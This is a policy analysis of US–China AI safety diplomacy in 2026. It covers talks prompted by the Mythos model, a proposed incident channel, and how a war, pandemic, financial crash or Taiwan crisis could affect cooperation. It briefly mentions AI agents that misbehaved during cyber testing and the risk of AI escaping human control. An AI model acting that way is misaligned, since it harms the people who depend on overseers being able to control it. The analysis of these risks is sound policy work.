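The talks continued despite these disputes. Chinese officials met Bessent 12 days after the accusations against the six firms, and Xi met Trump three days after the new chip restrictions. Neither government publicly made AI talks conditional on settling those disputes. By contrast, in 2022 China suspended its climate talks with the United States over a visit to Taiwan. The difference in 2026 may reflect a wider improvement in relations, since both governments also wanted a trade deal. It is therefore unclear whether the AI dialogue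 would survive a more serious dispute.

### Did hacking displace other AI risks?

Hacking dominated the American agenda. In May Bessent wanted to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and in September the US planned to raise the issue of AI cyberattacks. This focus could have crowded out other dangers, such as AI that helps people design biological weapons or that escapes human control.

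The official US–China talks, however, had little cooperation to crowd out. The two governments had held no formal discussions of AI risk for two years, and without the alarm over Mythos they would probably have continued to hold none. Other risks therefore lost no official discussion time and may have gained some.

Views in China suggest that the alarm spread to related dangers. In 2024 Chinese delegates treated loss of control as an academic concern. In May 2026 researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of growing AI risk and warned that loss of control could lead to nuclear, biological and financial problems. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed loss of control, fraud and attacks on infrastructure as subjects for cooperation. The newsletter aisafetychina notes that such views do not represent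 government policy, and it does not compare them with the same people's views before Mythos.

Three American researchers and policy specialists who visited China unofficially between 22 and 28 April also found a basis for structured talks on loss of control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. Their visit suggests that interest in AI risks extended beyond hacking even when Mythos was most in the news.

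Crowding out is more likely inside the new dialogue, because its meetings will be short and infrequent. The September announcements do not exclude any risk, but they name none, and the one specific measure deals with incidents. A focus on incidents favours dangers that appear as sudden events. A company that gradually gives AI agents more control over its systems may have no incident to report until it is too late to reverse the change.

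The choice of officials could narrow the agenda further. In May China suggested that its vice finance minister and Bessent lead the talks, but Chen notes that neither ministry specialises in AI. Treasury officials are better placed to judge a threat to banks than a biological one. Bessent and He were also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths, with important deadlines for both on 10 November. If those negotiations had gone badly, the people responsible for AI might have neglected it without ever deciding to drop it.

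### The UN and American allies

The UN's main AI bodies predate the incidents of 2026. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. The 2026 incidents may have given these efforts more to discuss.

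The incidents also did not change the American position on global rules. In February the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour. In September, after the summer's break-ins, Kratsios rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". Stan reports that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. An agreement between two governments leaves out the countries that use their models, and Cai has argued that global AI governance must not become a closed club of technological powers.

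Allies seem to have continued cooperating mostly through older relationships. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own report on AI agents that misbehaved during cyber testing, which gave other governments evidence that did not come from a company. An international network of such institutes had existed since 2024. In December, the US government briefed Britain on new weaknesses in cryptography through the kind of intelligence relationship the two countries have had since the Second World War.

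Some of the strongest responses to the 2026 incidents were domestic, as after the WannaCry attack. After meeting bank leaders about Mythos, Bessent privately advised that the US government review future models before their release. The administration then set up a review system that the German Marshall Fund describes as only nominally voluntary. Domestic reviews could help international cooperation later, because a government cannot warn others about dangers that its own companies have not disclosed to it.

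### What exists in December 2026

Governments can talk about AI without having a way to warn each other, and can announce a hotline that nobody is able to use. Limits would require more still, since each government would have to give up something it wants to do. At the start of December, the United States and China had got this far:

| | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Yes | Officials met in September, and the presidents discussed AI in September and November |
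| Announced channel | Yes | Both governments published the agreement in September |
| Working channel | Unconfirmed | The announcements gave no opening date or contact points |
| Binding limits | No | The understandings on nuclear and other military decisions are political promises |

The next round of the official dialogue was due in November. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen does not show that this round took place, because the round was to be a working session of specialists. A Council of Europe convention on AI is legally binding on countries that ratify it, but it dates from 2024, exempts national security and does not include China.

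The news about cryptography could be an early test of the channel. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government first and are withholding the details. The United States briefed British officials, who confirmed that the discovery is genuine, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

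Two rival companies had cooperated on what to disclose and when, though both were in the same country. The discovery may not count as an AI incident, since the models caused no harm. But Chinese banks and ministries may depend on the same cryptography, which would make this the kind of shared vulnerability Sun had in mind.

It also shows why governments might not use the channel when it matters. A government that learns of a weakness before its rival does could use it to read the rival's messages, and would lose that advantage by sending a warning. After a nuclear accident, silence brings little benefit beyond avoiding embarrassment. If the United States did warn China through the new channel, that would be strong evidence that the channel works and that the two governments will use it even when it puts them at some disadvantage.

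Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A definition of an incident, named contacts or a joint test of the line would be more useful there than another statement that humans should stay in control.

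## Would a crisis unrelated to AI help or hurt cooperation on AI safety?

The alarm over Mythos came from AI itself, but a crisis unrelated to AI has already interrupted diplomacy between the United States and China. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and President Trump postponed a visit to Beijing planned for 31 March to 2 April. He met President Xi there on 14 May, six weeks late, and they agreed to hold talks on AI.

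### What the March summit would have covered

Neither government published an agenda for March, but press reports suggest that AI safety was barely on it, if at all. Before the war, Buckley expected trade, Taiwan and restrictions on technology to dominate (*Donald Trump look ahead to summit with China's Xi*, New York Times). When Trump postponed the trip, *Trump postpones trip to Beijing as Iran war delays China reset* (Hunnicutt, 2026) listed the disputes that would have to wait: Taiwan, tariffs, computer chips, illegal drugs, rare earths and agriculture. Chips matter to AI, but the dispute was over who could buy them. Before the May summit, two American officials said AI would feature prominently in the leaders' talks for the first time, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

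AI could still have come up in March. Trump and Xi had named it as a promising area for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 (Fudan University, *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing*, 2026). But there is no sign that officials were preparing to discuss it. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, said that only the economic channel had been active in the preparations (Hass, Czin and colleagues, *The delayed Trump-Xi summit, Iran, and the US-China relationship*, 2026).

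The US and China continued economic talks during the Iran war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his Chinese counterparts finished two days of talks in Paris on 16 March, just as Trump was asking to delay his summit with Xi. The Americans pressed China to buy more aircraft and fuel, Euronews (2026) reports. The two sides also discussed exports of advanced chips and planned to continue their economic dialogue, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Postpones Summit With Xi as Iran War Rages On*.

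The war may have kept the March agenda narrow. On 9 March, Hass told Semafor that Iran and a shortage of time seemed to be "squeezing the level of ambition" for the visit. Bloomberg Government's *China Irked by Last Minute Scramble to Plan Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reported that Chinese officials were frustrated with American preparations that might limit the summit to trade and leave out security. However, Hass's colleague Pattie Kim noted that people were already worried about the thin preparation before the first strikes on Iran, so the war explains only part of the narrow agenda.

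### What the delay cost

The delay probably did little harm to cooperation on AI safety, because the two governments had not held official talks on AI since 2024 and neither seems to have planned to restart them in March.

Slow preparation delayed the AI talks more than the war did. The war's six-week delay could still matter if it pushed back every later step by the same amount. But the wait after the May summit was about three times as long, since the AI talks the leaders had agreed to did not begin until September. In late July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had not decided who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. One source expected China to take another month to choose which ministries to send.

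The delay may even have helped. If Trump and Xi had met on 31 March, they could not have discussed Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, after the original dates for the summit had passed. The week of the announcement, Bessent and Jay Powell, the head of the US central bank, summoned the chiefs of several large banks at short notice to discuss it, according to The New York Times' *Bessent and Powell's A.I. Anxiety*. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that by the end of the month, press reports had confirmed that AI would be on the summit agenda.

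But it was a coincidence that the war delayed the summit until after the release of Mythos. The two leaders also planned to meet up to four times in 2026. If they had met in March, they could have discussed Mythos at their next meeting, or Bessent could have raised it with his Chinese counterparts sooner. The delay may therefore have brought the agreement forward by a few months at most. It could just as easily have hurt the chances of an agreement, because the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models during the delay.

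The war's effect on trust was also mixed. Jon Czin of Brookings suggested that the postponed visit gave the Trump administration a reason to avoid new measures against China until the leaders had met. He said relations with Beijing were a relative bright spot in Trump's foreign policy, given the wars and other troubles elsewhere. But Beijing had opposed the war and rejected an American request to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said the war had made dealings between the two countries harder, though he did not think the summit was in danger (Reuters' *Trump's summit delay casts pall over US-China trade truce*).

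This was a mild test because China was not fighting in the war and both governments wanted the summit to go ahead. The case shows that AI diplomacy can survive a distant war, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis that set the two countries against each other.

### Military AI in the Iran war

The American military used AI more extensively in Iran than in any previous war, according to *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026). The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, analysed data from many sources and recommended possible operations. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its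 software was at fault.

Some people called for limits on military AI during the war. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) urged the US and Chinese governments to hold a cabinet-level meeting on military "red lines" by the end of the year. It also proposed that the United States require approval for AI systems used in lethal targeting, similar to the formal written finding the president must issue for covert operations. Officials considered including autonomous weapons among the risks covered in the new AI talks, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

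None of this shows that the war made governments want limits, since the November understanding was vague and may only have extended the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* calls regulating military AI an "almost unfathomable goal" for the two countries, because they trust each other least in that area and compliance would be hardest to verify.

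The war may also have made China's armed forces more eager to compete. Czin worried that successful American operations in Venezuela and Iran would have an "invigorating effect" on the Chinese military. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, when American precision-guided weapons influenced China's plans to modernise its forces. Czin was discussing American operations in general, not AI, so this is only indirect evidence. Still, a military that sees a rival choose targets faster has an obvious reason to want the same ability.

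On balance, the war gave people more reason to talk about military AI, but there is no good evidence that it made either government more willing to accept restrictions.

### Why AI talks are easy to interrupt

AI changes much faster than the climate. China's suspension of climate talks in 2022 lasted about 11 months, and the work could resume on much the same problem. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, expected Chinese models to match the abilities of Mythos soon. If AI talks stopped for 11 months, one country might gain a dangerous ability and the other might match it without any official contact about it.

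AI development is also concentrated in a few places. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in *What will happen when Trump meets Xi?* (Czin, 2026) that the United States and China develop virtually all of the most advanced and widely used models. An agreement between them could therefore cover most of the danger without the consent of nearly 200 countries, but a quarrel between them could stop almost all useful negotiation. When Russia's seven partners on the Arctic Council stopped working with it, they could still run projects together. American allies could likewise keep cooperating on AI without China, but that would leave out many of the leading models.

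The US–China talks on AI have few institutions to keep them going. Unfinished business at a UN climate conference can pass automatically to the next one, but the two governments must arrange each AI meeting themselves. Other channels between them are scarce too. The Biden administration restored around 20 working mechanisms with China, but fewer than half a dozen were still active before the May summit, according to Brookings' *Beyond trade*. Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, described contact between the presidents as the only remaining guardrail. A crisis that occupied both presidents could therefore stop progress in the AI talks even if neither government wanted that.

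The small number of people involved could also be an advantage, because a few officials could keep an incident channel open by telephone during an emergency that made a 20,000-person conference impossible.

The next three scenarios apply evidence from earlier crises to events that have not happened. They are reasoning, not findings.

### A severe pandemic

If a new virus killed several times as many people as COVID-19, public attention to AI would probably fall steeply, as attention to climate change did in 2020. Worry about AI might not fall, and could rise if people thought AI could help someone make the next virus. But most of the evidence on worry is about climate change, and opinions about AI, a less familiar danger, may be easier to change.

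What happened to work on drug-resistant infections applies less well to AI safety. Countries moved microbiologists and laboratory machines to COVID-19 because both problems needed them, but an expert on whether AI systems deceive their developers would be of little use in a hospital laboratory. The AI safety specialists most likely to move to a pandemic response are those who test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, so a pandemic could weaken that part of AI safety just when it looked most important.

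Money should be a smaller problem at first. AI safety institutes cost little compared with a pandemic response, and governments can borrow in a crisis, as they did heavily in 2020. Cuts could come years later, when governments try to reduce their debts.

A future outbreak could damage trust more than COVID-19 did. Thornton wrote that mistrust between the American and Chinese governments had "skyrocketed" since that pandemic, and the two governments never settled where the virus came from. In a future outbreak, they might also argue over whether AI had helped to design the virus, which might carry no sign of AI's involvement. If the evidence lay in an AI company's private records, a rival government would have little reason to accept the company's account of them.

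Some people who study AI warning shots go further, arguing that a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI companies continued to build more powerful systems. By the time ministers returned to AI, it might be too late for effective rules. Their argument concerned a pandemic that AI had helped to cause, but the same reasoning would apply to a natural one.

Everything depends on whether AI development would slow too. Suppose governments need 24 months of work to prepare rules for a dangerous kind of AI, and companies are 36 months from building it. A pandemic then halves the governments' work for 18 months:

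| | Rules ready | Dangerous AI arrives | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pandemic | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |
| AI development continues as before | month 33 | month 36 | 3 months |
| AI development slows by a quarter | month 33 | month 40.5 | 7.5 months |
| AI development slows by half | month 33 | month 45 | 12 months |
| AI development speeds up by a quarter | month 33 | month 31.5 | 1.5 months too late |

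In this example, a pandemic does no harm if it slows AI companies as much as it slows governments. It is most dangerous if it makes companies work faster, which could happen if governments turned to AI to find drugs and replace sick workers.

COVID-19 did not noticeably slow AI development. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and that November Google's DeepMind announced a major advance in predicting the shapes of proteins. Many AI researchers could work from home, and private investment in AI roughly doubled in 2021. This supports the argument that a pandemic would burden governments more than AI companies.

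The precedent is weaker for a much deadlier virus. Companies now need enormous data centres, which people cannot build from home, and a disease that killed many people of working age could close construction sites, chip factories and power stations. But Chan points out that AI agents can already operate on their own for hours, so companies might depend less on healthy staff than they did in 2020. The argument is therefore most convincing for a pandemic bad enough to occupy governments for years, but mild enough that factories and the electricity grid keep running.

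The argument that a crisis would crowd out cooperation on AI safety also assumes that governments would otherwise have used the time well. The United States and China held no official AI talks for two years, even though no pandemic was distracting them. If they would have done nothing anyway, a pandemic would crowd out very little.

### A financial crash that includes AI companies

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion in May 2026, and that there was already concern about a bubble. Higher interest rates or disappointing profits could start a crash without an AI incident.

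Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis suggests that the public would give AI safety a lower priority in a downturn. During COVID-19, economic fear also shifted people's priorities from the environment towards growth. If the public cared less about AI safety, politicians might loosen rules on AI companies in the hope of saving jobs. Aid budgets shrank for years after some banking crises, so an international AI body that depends on voluntary contributions from governments could lose funding too.

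Private funding could disappear much faster. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid for a charitable fund that had committed more than $160 million by September 2022, some of it to AI safety. The exchange collapsed two months later, and many groups never received the money they were promised. A general market crash could hurt several technology donors at once.

Unlike the 2008 crisis, a crash in AI shares would also hit the companies creating the danger. Firms that could no longer raise money would postpone data centres and train fewer large models, which in the example above would delay the arrival of dangerous AI. But the effect might not last. After the dot-com crash of 2000, American technology shares lost more than three quarters of their value, but internet use kept growing. A bankrupt AI company's chips would still work, and a richer rival or a government could buy them cheaply.

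A financial crash would probably strain officials' time most. Bessent and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, handled early preparations for the AI talks, and both would have to deal with failing banks. According to Fudan University's analysis, the two governments gave AI to their trade negotiators partly because those officials already met often. This is convenient in normal times, but in a crash it would leave the AI talks to the busiest people in either government.

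The same overlap could help. The 2008 crisis led finance ministers to meet constantly and strengthen an existing body. American regulators already treat models such as Mythos as a possible threat to banks, so they might add AI to an agreement on financial stability. They would be much less likely to add the danger of AI escaping human control.

A crash could also give governments leverage. When the EU borrowed for its recovery from COVID-19, it required countries to spend part of the money on the climate. A government that rescued an AI company could require independent safety tests. It would need to prepare the conditions in advance, because rescues often happen over a weekend. But it might decide that a company worth saving was a national asset in the race with China and protect it from restrictions.

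The balance of power between the two countries would also matter. Bessent believes China wants to discuss guardrails because the United States is ahead. If he is right, a crash that hurt American companies most could make China less interested in talks. It could also make Washington more interested, since a country that fears losing its lead has more to gain from mutual limits.

### A confrontation over Taiwan

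A confrontation over Taiwan would be the most direct threat to AI talks, because it would set the two main AI powers against each other. Something short of a blockade might also interrupt the talks. Before the Iran war, Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Buckley that a new package of American arms for Taiwan could derail Trump's visit to Beijing.

China suspended climate and military talks with the United States in 2022 after a single visit to Taiwan. A naval blockade or an exchange of fire would be far more serious, so a suspension of AI talks would probably last longer. But China could also be less willing to give up AI talks. In 2022 it thought the United States wanted the talks more than China did, whereas it may now see AI as a danger to itself. The two countries' AI talks also continued through new American chip restrictions in November 2026.

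A military crisis involving China would draw attention and money towards military AI. Voters would hear more about AI than they would in a pandemic, but mainly as a weapon. Commanders would want new systems quickly, which would leave less time for testing. Officials who might have negotiated safety standards would be working on sanctions and evacuation plans. American allies might share more information on AI with each other, as they did on other matters after Russia invaded Ukraine, but have less contact with China.

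AI development could slow sharply because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A long blockade would probably delay new data centres more than COVID-19 did. It would not disable the chips already in use, which both governments might reserve for their armed forces.

The incident channel would be most valuable in such a crisis, when one side could mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. Officials who might have days to investigate a failed power grid in peacetime might have only minutes if warships were facing each other near Taiwan, and each side would have reason to suspect the other of causing the failure.

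The Cuban Missile Crisis led to a hotline and a partial test ban, which offers some hope that a frightening confrontation could produce cooperation. But the superpowers avoided war, and a proposal for the ban already existed, whereas no proposal for cooperation on AI safety is as developed.

Cooperation on the International Space Station survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine because each side needed the other, and a channel for AI warnings might survive a crisis for the same reason. An AI warning can prevent a mistake that would hurt the sender as much as the receiver. But so can a call between military commanders, and China suspended those calls in 2022 for more than two years.
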